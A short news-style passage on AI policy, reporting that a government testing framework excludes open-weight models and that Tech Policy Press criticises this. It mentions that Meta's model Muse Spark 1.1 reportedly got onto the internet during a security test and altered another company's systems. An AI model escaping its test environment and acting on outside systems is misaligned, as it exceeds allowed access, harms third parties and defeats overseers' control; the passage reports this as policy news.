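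The current administration left open-weight models out of its testing framework, showing little interest in using voluntary measures to limit weight release. Tech Policy Press criticises that decision, citing Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which the framework would not cover. Under the accord, Meta's new auditor could examine such a model before release, but only Meta could decide to withhold it.
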